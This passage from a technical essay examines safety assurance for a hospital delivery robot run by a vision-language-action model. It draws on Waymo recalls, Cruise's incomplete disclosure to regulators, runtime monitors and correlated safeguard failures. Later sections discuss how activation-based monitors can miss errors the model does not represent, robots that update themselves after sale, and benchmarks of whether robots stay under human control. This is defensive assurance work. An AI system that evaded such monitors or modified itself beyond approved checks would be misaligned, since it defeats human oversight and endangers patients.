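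Suitable staff are probably scarce too. A notified body must have people with relevant technical knowledge, but someone who has spent 20 years testing light curtains may never have examined a neural network. To check the maker's claim that a feature responds to hands, an assessor would need the skill to probe activations, enough computing power to do so, and access to the weights. The regulation guarantees none of these for a VLA. It does require assessors to protect trade secrets, which weakens one of the maker's main arguments against giving them access.

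The Commission could bring more robots under independent assessment by adding a category to the list. The regulation permits this for machines with a serious inherent risk if either recognised standards are missing or the methods for judging the risk are uncertain. Both are true of VLAs. However, the Commission must also consider accident data from at least the previous four years, and new robots don't have any. It might therefore not require independent assessment until after injuries that the assessment could have prevented.

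### The case against heavy approval

Critics of prior approval have some good arguments. Le Fil Robotique reports that Peggy Johnson, chief executive of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, wants voluntary, industry-led standards instead of binding rules, and notes that Agility has a commercial interest in the outcome. But the EU's experience partly supports her, because lawmakers had to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties when the standards companies needed were not ready. Heavy approval requirements also favour large companies, which can spread the cost over many robots.

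A stronger argument is that approval comes when the evidence is weakest. Neither 50,000 miles of testing nor 300 test approaches to a face can establish the rate of a rare accident. A regulator that insisted on proof would keep every robot off the market, but accepting less would mean issuing a certificate that looks more reassuring than it should. Delaying approval also does harm if the robot is safer than what it replaces.

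The hospital can estimate the harm from delaying deployment. Its robots would make 146,000 deliveries a year. If catering staff spill a hot drink on someone once in 50,000 deliveries and the robots would do so once in 100,000, a year's delay causes about one and a half extra spills. If the robots actually spill once in 10,000 deliveries, a year of use without any check causes about 12 more spills than the staff would. A few months of assessment therefore seems reasonable for this robot, but the same delay would be much harder to justify for a car that prevented deaths.

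The argument also depends on whether mistakes are noticed early and do limited harm. Spills are easy to see, so a hospital could start with lukewarm drinks on one ward and expand as the evidence grew, much as California's permits for self-driving cars first require a safety driver and later allow cars without one. But the wrong food can kill a patient on the first day, so an outside assessor should test the barcode check and the patient records behind it before the robot serves its first meal.

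## Reporting, recalls and updates after deployment

Once the robot is working on a ward, its maker and the hospital can record incidents, compare them with the safety case's predictions, restrict or fix the robot when they don't match, and check whether the fix worked. Self-driving taxi companies have gone through this process in public several times, and the last step has caused the most trouble.

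### Indicators that reopen the safety case

UL 4600, the safety-case standard for autonomous vehicles, calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each tied to a particular claim or assumption in the safety case. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim may be false, and the maker has to reopen that part of the argument. The number of meals delivered does not qualify, because no value of it would contradict a claim.

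The hospital could start with two.

| Indicator | What it checks | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hot spills on a person | The claim of at most one per 100,000 deliveries | A second spill within 10,000 deliveries of the last one |
| Early reaches in a random sample of 1,000 recorded handovers each month | The assumption that patients reach early in at most one delivery in 50 | More than 30 in one sample |

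If the robots spilled at exactly the permitted rate, a second spill would follow that soon only about one time in ten. Crossing the first threshold is therefore a good reason to doubt the claim, but the warning comes late. Robots that spilled at ten times the permitted rate would take about 65 days on average to cross it, and by then they would have spilled tea on two or three people.

The second indicator can give a warning before anyone is hurt. If the assumed rate of one in 50 holds, a monthly sample should contain about 20 early reaches and would exceed 30 by chance in about one month in 80. If the true rate doubled to one in 25, the sample would exceed 30 about 94% of the time. At the doubled rate, with one spill in 4,000 early reaches, handovers alone would use up the whole allowance of one spill per 100,000 deliveries. People should count the early reaches, because the robot may fail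 to notice the ones it handles badly.

Some events should reopen the safety case even if they happen only once. For example, the hospital's claim about dietary restrictions allows no errors, so a single forbidden meal should reopen the case.

The robots can often keep working while the maker investigates a fault. If the fault is in handing cups to people, for example, they could put the cups on the bedside table instead. Checking the fix takes time. If a fault used to appear about every 25 days, there is a 37% chance of 25 days without it even if the fix did nothing. It takes about 75 days without the fault to bring that chance down to 5%. The maker can check sooner if it can stage the situation that caused the fault.

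### A recall for passing school buses

In American states, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, some of Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping. Waymo explained why in a filing that the road safety regulator NHTSA published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had long had a feature that stops them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how they predict what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved off.

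Waymo detected the first known case through its own monitoring on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall on 10 December, after the updates were complete. An American recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy, so a company can carry one out without moving any cars. This one covered all 3,067 vehicles that had the faulty software, whether or not they had passed a bus.

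Waymo listed 12 police citations and no collisions. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's schools documented another six (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). In one of the Austin cases, a student was crossing the street. Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, but the company refused because it considered its fixes sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

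The incidents continued. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

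The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, but this looks like a different failure from the one in the recall. The car stopped and sent a sensible question, so a software change that fully fixed the original fault would not have prevented this failure. When a robot in the hospital requests help from a nurse, its safety depends on the answer, so the safety case should include an error rate for those answers.

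On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. Most of the school bus incidents that NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the software update was complete. NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

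The fact that most incidents came after the update is weak evidence about whether it helped, because the faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the fix could be nearly a year. If there had been 10 incidents in the first two months and 15 in the next twelve, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen by three quarters. But if a safety case claims that the cars wait for school buses, repeated incidents count against that claim even at the lower rate.

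### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with roadworks took longer to develop. The dates up to June come from the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the dates of the later incidents come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned work zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it handled closures. |
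| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. |
| 8 June | Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updated the software, and began returning to freeways on 25 June. |
| 1 October – 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. |
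| 19 November | Waymo filed a new recall, covering 4,488 vehicles. |

The records give two dates for what may be the same incident. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), citing California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), reports that three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. The recall filing describes three vehicles entering coned-off lanes on 9 November. Either this happened twice within five days or one of the dates is wrong. The difference matters because Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", in the filing's words (quoted in Wilkins, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, 2026). An incident on 9 November would show that the update was not enough, rather than only that one was needed.

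California restricted Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety". It also mentioned a second incident, in which a Waymo tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they return to freeways, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Until then, it can test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in other states.

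Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November, for cars that respond wrongly to hand signals. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions but then lost sight of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had completed the update for hand signals on 6 November but was still working on a remedy for closed lanes.

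Cars entered closed lanes again after each correction, possibly because the corrections were too specific to the incidents that prompted them. Better information about planned closures would help with the signs in Phoenix, but less with cones that a crew had just put out near San Francisco. The hospital robot's maker could make the same mistake. If the robot spills on a patient lying flat, the maker should also test it with people who are propped on one elbow, sitting in a chair or reaching with the other hand.

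Another reason may be uncertainty about the cause. In the June filing, Waymo wrote that its cars were giving too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". These faults need different remedies, and inspecting the deployed model could help engineers distinguish them. If they can read "this lane is closed" from the activations while the car drives into the lane, the car has probably recognised the closure, and they should look at how it weighs the closure against other hazards.

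The follow-up reports that NHTSA requires after a recall won't show whether the remedy works. *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), NHTSA's letter on the June recall, required eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones. Such reports mainly track how many vehicles have received the remedy. That count is useful when owners have to bring cars to a garage, but a company that owns its fleet can update every vehicle in two weeks, even if the new software doesn't fix the problem.

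Restricting where and when the cars drive is quicker than fixing them, and it can be done without knowing the cause of a fault. In April 2026 Waymo tightened its weather limits because its cars could drive into standing water, as NHTSA recorded, and in May it restricted freeway driving. It refused to restrict driving around schools, which would have affected many more trips. A hospital should agree on such restrictions with its robots' maker before deployment, when neither side is losing money from them.

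### How a low crash rate and a recurring fault can both be true

In September 2026 Waymo said that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo had described the company's method in 2025, when the cars had driven 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They counted the crashes Waymo had reported to NHTSA, sorted them by severity and divided by the miles driven. For human drivers, they used police crash records and mileage estimates from the same areas, adjusted for where Waymo's cars drive and for injuries not reported to the police. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%).

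Critics object that the company is evaluating its own safety, although the crash data are public and others can repeat much of the calculation. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so a sober driver in a new car would be a harder standard to beat. The 2025 comparison covered ordinary streets but not freeways, so it provided no evidence about freeway work zones. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the writing of UL 4600, has argued that much more driving is needed to compare death rates, and that a good average does not excuse a car that repeatedly drives negligently in particular situations.

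The arithmetic supports him on the second point. A car's overall crash rate $\lambda$ is an average of its rates $\lambda_k$ in different situations, weighted by the share of miles $w_k$ that it drives in each:

$$\lambda = \sum_k w_k \lambda_k$$

Suppose human drivers have 0.20 serious crashes per million miles and a driverless car has 0.01, which is 95% fewer. Now suppose one mile in 10,000 is in a closed lane, where the driverless car's rate is 8 per million miles, or 40 times the human average. Closed lanes add only 0.0008 to the car's overall rate. The car still has 94.6% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but it is much more dangerous to people working in those lanes than you would expect from its overall rate.

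Waymo reported no collisions from the closed-lane events, so they added nothing to its crash count. The lack of collisions is only modestly reassuring. For example, if the 25 school-bus violations in Austin and Atlanta were independent and none led to a collision, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a collision per violation would still be about one in nine.

The average matters most when a regulator decides whether the cars should be on the road at all. If Waymo's figure is even roughly right, banning them everywhere would probably cause more injuries than it prevented. The rate in work zones matters more for deciding whether they should drive on freeways, and California limited its ban accordingly.

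### Cruise and the missing part of the video

Regulators can only make such decisions if companies tell them what happened. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath and dragged her about six metres.

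Cruise's staff met regulators the next day. The DMV later said the staff had not shown it the part of the video with the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but its staff had not pointed out the dragging, and the company's first written report to NHTSA also left it out. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision.

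A law firm hired by Cruise blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive them. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following month.

The missing part of the account contained the most important evidence about the software. A human driver caused the first impact, and perhaps no car could have avoided the second. But Cruise's software then pulled over with a person under the car, and it could have done so again. The hospital should therefore keep its own copy of the robot's recordings, so that it doesn't have to rely on what the maker chooses to show after an accident.

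### Who has to report an accident with a robot

NHTSA's 2021 order requires companies to report specified crashes within a short deadline, whether or not the automated car was at fault. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later.

A car that passes a stopped school bus without touching anyone hasn't crashed, so a crash report wouldn't cover it. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the first investigation, cites media reports as the prompt. School buses in Austin have cameras that record passing cars, but a hospital bed has no similar camera, and a journalist is unlikely to film a robot that nearly spills tea.

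Neither the United States nor the EU has an equivalent of the vehicle order for home and hospital robots, but several other rules cover some accidents involving these robots.

| Rule | What triggers a report | A patient scalded by the hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| US consumer product law | Evidence of a defect that could seriously injure people; the company has 24 hours | Probably not covered, though a home robot would be |
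| US medical device rules | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | Covered only if the robot is a medical device |
| US workplace rules | Workers' deaths and severe injuries | Not covered, because patients aren't workers |
| EU product safety rules | Deaths and serious harm caused by consumer products | Probably not covered |
| EU Machinery Regulation | The maker concludes that its machine presents a risk | Covered once the maker reaches that conclusion |

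By August 2028, the EU is due to add a duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI in machines. Whether the duty will cover the hospital robot depends on which learned parts perform safety functions, and that is not yet settled.

Most of these duties start with serious harm or with a company's own judgement that its product is defective, so they would not reveal a pattern of small spills. The hospital can fill much of this gap with a contract that requires the maker to collect reports of every spill, near-spill and wrong tray from all its customers, along with the number of deliveries, and to share the totals. One hospital needs 250 days to reach 100,000 deliveries, but fifty such hospitals would reach that total in five days. Without shared reports, each hospital might see only one spill and attribute it to chance.

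### What expires when the model changes

A fix usually requires new software, and often a retrained model. Retraining changes the network's weights, so some of the evidence in the safety case no longer applies.

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Tests of the force limiter and barcode check | Still valid if their hardware and software are the same |
| How often patients reach early | Probably still valid, unless the robot's new movements encourage people to reach sooner |
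| Staged handovers | Expired |
| Corrections for the simulator's errors | Expired, because these errors depend on how the robot moves |
| Probes, features and steering results | Expired until engineers repeat them |
| The runtime monitor's threshold | Expired, because the maker set it using the old model's activations |

A maker that repeats only the tests that seem related to a change can miss faults in other features. In Waymo's August 2025 release, for example, engineers changed how the cars predict other road users' behaviour, and the fault appeared in an older feature for giving way to buses. Tests of the new predictions alone could have shown an improvement and still missed the effect on school buses.

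Repeating the 12,000 staged reaches takes 25 days, so a maker releasing monthly updates would be testing almost constantly. It can first run the old and new versions through the same simulated handovers and closely examine every case where they differ. It can also introduce the update on one ward and keep the old version ready. But at 200 deliveries a day, two weeks on one ward would provide only 2,800 deliveries. Even with no spills, the upper bound on the spill rate would be about one in 930, so a gradual introduction can catch gross faults but can't replace the trials.

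### Change plans agreed in advance

Medical device regulators face the same problem with diagnostic software that its makers want to keep improving. In 2022 the US Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If a later update stays within the plan and passes the tests, the maker can release it without a new application. Other updates may need a new review.

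For example, the maker of a program that looks for eye disease might plan to retrain it on pictures from a new camera. The plan would specify the test pictures, the minimum share of diseased eyes the retrained program must detect, and what happens if the program misses that minimum.

The hospital and the robot's maker could write a similar plan into their contract. It might allow retraining on recordings from new wards, but not extending the robot's use to new tasks or younger patients. Every update would have to pass the staged handovers and refusal tests, whichever part of the model had changed. The plan would also name the people who can order a return to the old version.

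An update plan is easier to follow for the eye program, because its maker can test a new version on thousands of stored pictures in an afternoon. The robot is harder to test because it moves among people, who react to what it does. Planning is still worthwhile under EU law, because the Machinery Regulation has special rules for changes that the maker did not plan, that increase risk and that require new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine, so a hospital that retrained the robot itself could become responsible for assessing it.

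### Robots that learn after sale

A change plan assumes that a person releases each new version. Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, survey research on robots that would update themselves. They describe a robot's state at stage $\tau$, written $s_\tau$, by five components: its policy, its perception, its memory, its way of dividing tasks into steps, and its information about its own body. While the robot works, these stay fixed. In a slower cycle, lasting hours to months, it uses its experience $e_\tau$ to produce a new state:

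$$s_{\tau+1} = \mathcal{E}(s_\tau, e_\tau, \theta_\tau)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the learning process and $\theta_\tau$ its settings, which can also change. Nguyen and colleagues count an update as self-evolution only if it comes from the robot's experience, lasts, and involves some initiative by the robot.

A robot with memory can become dangerous even if its policy's weights don't change. Suppose it stores the fact that a patient likes tea at four o'clock, then brings a cup when the patient is fasting before an operation. Only its memory has changed, so testing the policy alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

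Nguyen and colleagues want every update to pass a check before it takes effect. In this check, a learned world model would predict what the updated robot will do, and people would supervise the process. If the model's training data include few spills, it may fail to predict them, and an update that causes spills may be approved.

The survey also identifies two gaps in existing safeguards. Current systems don't explicitly prevent an update from removing an ability that safety depends on, such as stopping for a hand. They also largely fail to account for changes to the robot's body, such as a worn gripper pad that can make a formerly safe grip too weak. The survey proposes measuring how often updates make a robot less safe, but finds no standard benchmark for robots that keep changing.

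If each robot learned separately, the hospital's robots would soon behave differently from one another. The results of the staged handovers would not exactly describe any of them, and a spill rate pooled across hospitals would no longer be the rate for any one version. Nguyen and colleagues note a trend towards putting updates in small modules that engineers can remove, which makes it easier to undo a bad change but doesn't make the old trials valid again.

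The hospital would be safer if its robots recorded what happens on the ward but did not learn from it there. The maker could retrain one model on the recordings, test it and give every robot the same version. The robots could still update a map of where the beds and chairs are, as long as the maker has tested them with wrong and outdated maps.

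## Combining the layers into one decision

Before the robot starts work, someone at the hospital has to decide whether the evidence as a whole is good enough. The table shows how far each kind of evidence or safeguard covers the four hazards. Monitors and physical limits have their own column because they can prevent harm as well as measure it.

| Hazard | Inspection of internals | Trials before deployment | Monitors and limits at work | Outside oversight |
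|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot spill on a person | Partly covers: shows which cues matter, but gives no rate | Covers, for the postures and cups tested | Partly covers: some spills come too fast for an alarm | Partly covers: the assessor may not have to examine the VLA |
| Blow from the arm | Does not cover | Covers: engineers can measure the force | Covers, if the force limiter works separately from the model | Partly covers: standards exist, but the maker may assess itself |
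| Food that breaks a dietary restriction | Partly covers: shows whether the record affects the choice of tray | Partly covers: no number of trials proves that errors never happen | Covers, if the barcode check has the right record | Partly covers, if the contract requires a test of the barcode check |
| Obeying an instruction it should refuse | Partly covers: can refute a claim that the model uses the word "not" | Partly covers: testers can try only some instructions | Does not cover most instructions | Does not cover: no standard lists what to refuse |

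No layer fully covers the last hazard, so the hospital will probably have to change what the robot is allowed to do. Several safeguards each reduce the risk from spills a little, and whether they are enough together depends on how often they fail at the same time.

### The arithmetic for a hot spill

A patient gets scalded only if the VLA makes an error that would spill the drink, the monitor doesn't catch it, and physical limits such as the lid and a speed limit don't prevent the harm. If $E$ is the error, $M$ a miss by the monitor and $L$ a failure of the limits, then

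$$P(\text{harm}) = P(E)\;P(M \mid E)\;P(L \mid E, M)$$

Suppose the maker's trials, which now include people lying flat, show that the VLA errs in 1 of 1,000 deliveries. Suppose also that the monitor misses 10% of these errors, and the limits fail to prevent harm in 10% of the errors it misses. If the failures are independent, 1 in 100,000 deliveries causes harm, which just meets the hospital's target.

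But the monitor reads the VLA's own activations. When a patient lies flat and reaches sideways, the network may represent the scene as if nobody were reaching. The arm keeps moving, and the monitor finds nothing unusual in the activations. If a fifth of all errors are like this, the monitor misses all of them and 10% of the others:

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.28$$

Harm then rises to 2.8 in 100,000, nearly three times the limit. The next table compares this with some other assumptions.

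| Assumption | Errors the monitor fails to stop | Harm per 100,000 deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| All failures are independent | 10% | 1.0 |
| The monitor can't detect a fifth of the errors | 28% | 2.8 |
| The same, but the monitor catches every other error | 20% | 2.0 |
| The monitor detects 90%, but a third of its alarms come too late | 40% | 4.0 |
| The monitor and the limits always fail together | 10% | 10.0 |

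Better training on errors that the monitor can already detect would not be enough, since even a perfect result on those errors would leave 2 in 100,000. The late alarms matter because, as Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues stress, a monitor can rank failures well and still warn at the wrong time.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, argue that a safeguard whose weaknesses differ from those of the other safeguards is often more useful than a more reliable one that shares them. They imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases, but if perfectly correlated, they do so 10% of the time.

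The hospital could apply this idea by adding a force sensor that detects a pull on the cup. Suppose the sensor misses 20% of errors, for reasons unrelated to the VLA's activations. Replacing the monitor with the sensor would lower the rate of harm from 2.8 to 2 in 100,000. Using both would lower it to about 0.56 in 100,000.

A second monitor is less useful if it mostly catches what the first one catches. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), researchers applied three monitors to a system that uses camera images to land an aircraft. One monitor had done well in an earlier experiment, but on corrupted images it added almost nothing to another monitor that was already rejecting them. The researchers also found that false alarms often offset the gains in safety.

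### Safeguards that fail together

In a common-cause failure, one fault defeats several safeguards. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) gives the example of the 2003 North American blackout, in which backup systems failed in the same way as the main ones because they were too similar.

Software engineers hoped to avoid such failures by having people write the same program separately and using the majority answer. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. Six versions never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed together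 on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as would be expected if they had failed independently. Students who had worked separately made similar mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of these.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI. At least two programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting in groups of three still reduced failures by about two thirds, from an average of 387 per million cases for single programs to 131. If the failures had been independent, the average for a group of three would have been below one.

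This also matters to a maker that uses one AI model to check another. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research in which different models' errors became more similar as the models became more capable. Models used as judges also favoured models that resembled them.

The case for assuming independence is strongest for sensors that work in different ways, such as cameras and radar. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) sets a target of one dangerous perception error in a billion hours. Testing that directly would take about a billion examples. If the sensing systems fail independently, about 100,000 examples are enough, with each system tested separately.

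Butler and Finelli object in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence when failures have to be so rare. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) agree in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, and add that some situations are hard to interpret, so very different systems may fail in them together. Citing the Cruise accident, they ask whether any set of test data would have included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels.

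The hospital needs much less extreme reliability, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that tests can support modest confidence in independence and reveal signs that it is missing. The maker could provoke 100 VLA errors in staged deliveries with lukewarm water and reject the monitor if it misses 18 or more. This rule would wrongly reject a monitor that misses 10% of errors only about one time in 100, and would wrongly accept one that misses 28% about as rarely. Ordinary deliveries would take 250 days to produce 100 errors, so the maker would have to stage difficult ones. The result would apply only to the kinds of error the maker managed to provoke.

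The calculation should also allow for the limits failing more often when the monitor has failed. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) does this for cars. In some of its experiments, the driving policy fails at a rate of one in 1,000 when perception has failed, compared with one in 100,000 or one in a million when perception works. If the hospital assumed the limits fail in 30% of the cases the monitor misses, the rate of harm would be 8.4 in 100,000.

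### Finding what the safeguards share

The reviewer can look for common causes by listing what the safeguards and the evidence share. The list should cover the whole system because, as Feng and colleagues observe, a robot's faults rarely stay in the part where they began.

| What they share | What can fail together | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| The wrist camera | The VLA, the face detector and any monitor that uses the images | Give the zone around the face its own sensor |
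| The VLA's activations | The VLA, its monitor and the inspection of its features | Add a sensor that doesn't use the model |
| The patient's record | The choice of tray, the barcode check and the refusal of drinks before surgery | Have a nurse confirm restrictions with the patient |
| The volunteers | Inspection, trials and the alarm threshold, if everyone was sitting up | Let the assessor choose different people and postures |
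| The maker's reports | The trial results and the outside approval, if the assessor only read the reports | Have the assessor run its own trials |

The last two rows concern evidence, which can have a common cause of failure just as safeguards can. An inspection, a trial and a monitor's test results may all look good because they used the same 30 healthy volunteers. Dung and Mai warn that methods based on a model's internal workings may fail if important behaviour has no stable representation there. That would affect both the inspection and the monitor.

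Designers can also arrange safeguards so that the most important claim doesn't depend on the least predictable part. Bloomfield and Rushby describe three systems in a nuclear plant. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within a safe range, and a shutdown system stops it if it leaves that range anyway. The safety claim depends on the shutdown system, which engineers have checked most thoroughly. The limitation system is useful because it makes shutdowns rarer.

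*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, called Simplex, in which a simple backup takes over from a capable but unverified controller when the system approaches danger. The backup must not depend on the controller's perception. If both use the same list of detected objects and a pedestrian is missing from it, neither can protect the pedestrian.

The hospital has a simple, separate backup against blows from the arm and against wrong trays. It doesn't have one for spills, because the lid and the speed limit reduce the danger but can't keep hot tea in a cup that a patient is pulling on.

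### Putting a number on confidence

Engineers have an established way to combine analysis of a design with tests of the finished system. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if a system has run for $n$ hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has about a 50% chance of running for another $n$ hours without failing. If analysis has also made engineers 95% confident that the system contains no faults, they can expect about $10n$ more hours without failure.

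The tenfold gain comes from understanding a system's design, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for neural networks at present. The hospital could claim the gain for the barcode check but not for the VLA, because inspection explains only parts of that model.

Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, propose a method that covers the whole argument. They describe confidence in a claim by three numbers that add up to 1: belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$. With $r$ observations for the claim, $s$ against it and a weight $W$ that is usually 2,

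$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+W}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+W}, \qquad u = \frac{W}{r+s+W}$$

Suppose an assessor has 18 results in favour of a claim and none against. Belief is then 0.9 and uncertainty 0.1. Another 18 results from an independent source would reduce the uncertainty to about 0.05. If both sets depend on the same volunteers, Herd and colleagues' rule for dependent evidence averages them, which leaves the uncertainty at 0.1. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that evidence presented as independent often isn't, for instance when several measurements use the same data or AI model.

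Each step from evidence to claim also has its own uncertainty. In Herd and colleagues' example, three pieces of evidence with beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 produce a belief of 0.74 in the top claim. Even if the evidence were certain, that belief would be only 0.86. These numbers describe confidence in an argument, so 0.74 doesn't mean that 74% of deliveries are safe. Herd and colleagues say that few practitioners use such methods, mainly because they take a lot of work and there is too little guidance on how to use them.

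The method is still useful for deciding where a piece of evidence belongs. Suppose all 600 of the maker's handovers with people sitting up were clean, but the "hand" feature was found to respond mostly to leaning. If the assessor counted this finding as one observation against the 600, disbelief would be less than 0.2%. But the finding is a defeater, so the assessor should reduce confidence in the step from the trials to the claim about all patients. All 600 trials then count for less as evidence about patients lying flat.

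### When the evidence conflicts

A mechanism that contradicts a claim should outweigh a good test score until further trials settle the question. The score covers only the conditions tested, and the mechanism may show where the robot will behave differently. For example, the finding about leaning is a specific reason to expect trouble with patients lying flat.

Engineers should also show that changing the activations changes what the arm does, because a successful probe isn't enough to make the finding sound. A sound finding is enough to withhold approval for the conditions it concerns, but it doesn't prove that the robot will spill. If the maker then runs enough trials with people lying flat and the robot does well, the reviewer should accept the result for those conditions.

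A failed test should count even if engineers found no fault when they inspected the model. If the robot spills in a trial, the spill still happened, and the engineers examined only some of the model's features. The spill should be discounted only if its cause could not occur on the ward. If a volunteer tripped over the robot, for example, the spill should still count, because patients and visitors could trip over it too.

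Incidents on the ward should prompt a review of both the trials and the inspection, because the trials may have left out something that happens in real conditions, or the maker may have misunderstood how the model works. Bloomfield and Rushby point to commercial aviation, where airlines report every incident promptly and investigators treat minor failures as possible warnings of serious ones. They cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps operating and some repairs are imperfect. This supports keeping the robot in use after a minor incident, but not after one that could have killed someone.

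### Three published schemes

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose a scheme with three layers: a safety test of the AI model, an independent assessment of the complete robot, and permission for one robot to do one kind of task at one site. Their example, a robot that delivers meals in a care home, is close to the hospital's. The robot's weighted average score is 857, but it scores only 720 for handling unfamiliar situations, where the minimum is 750. Because of this weakness, which would not be visible from the average alone, the robot gets conditional approval and has to work under supervision.

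To work with less supervision, the robot must complete at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one in 400 hours. A robot that needed help at four times that rate would still have about a 9% chance of passing a 400-hour trial. The trial is also too short to measure rare harm. At eight deliveries an hour, it would include 3,200 deliveries, and if none caused a spill, the upper bound on the spill rate would still be about 1 in 1,070 deliveries.

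Eide and Holt describe ARC as a proposal for testing, and their care-home scores are invented. Both belong to the company that created two of the three layers, and the company could benefit if others adopted ARC. ARC doesn't require inspection of the model's internal workings and has no calculation for safeguards that fail together. Its most useful idea for the hospital is probably that permission is tied to a site and lapses when results get worse. An injury to a vulnerable person would cancel the permission automatically.

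*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) combines tests of whether a robot respects permissions, recovers from faults, copes with software updates, obeys human commands and keeps adequate records. The researchers ran four planning programs through 125 scenarios in simulated homes. Three completed 88% to 90% of the tasks, but scored 0.58 to 0.72 out of 1 overall for staying under control. The fourth, which had explicit checks on permissions, updates and human commands, scored 0.94 but completed only 70% of the tasks.

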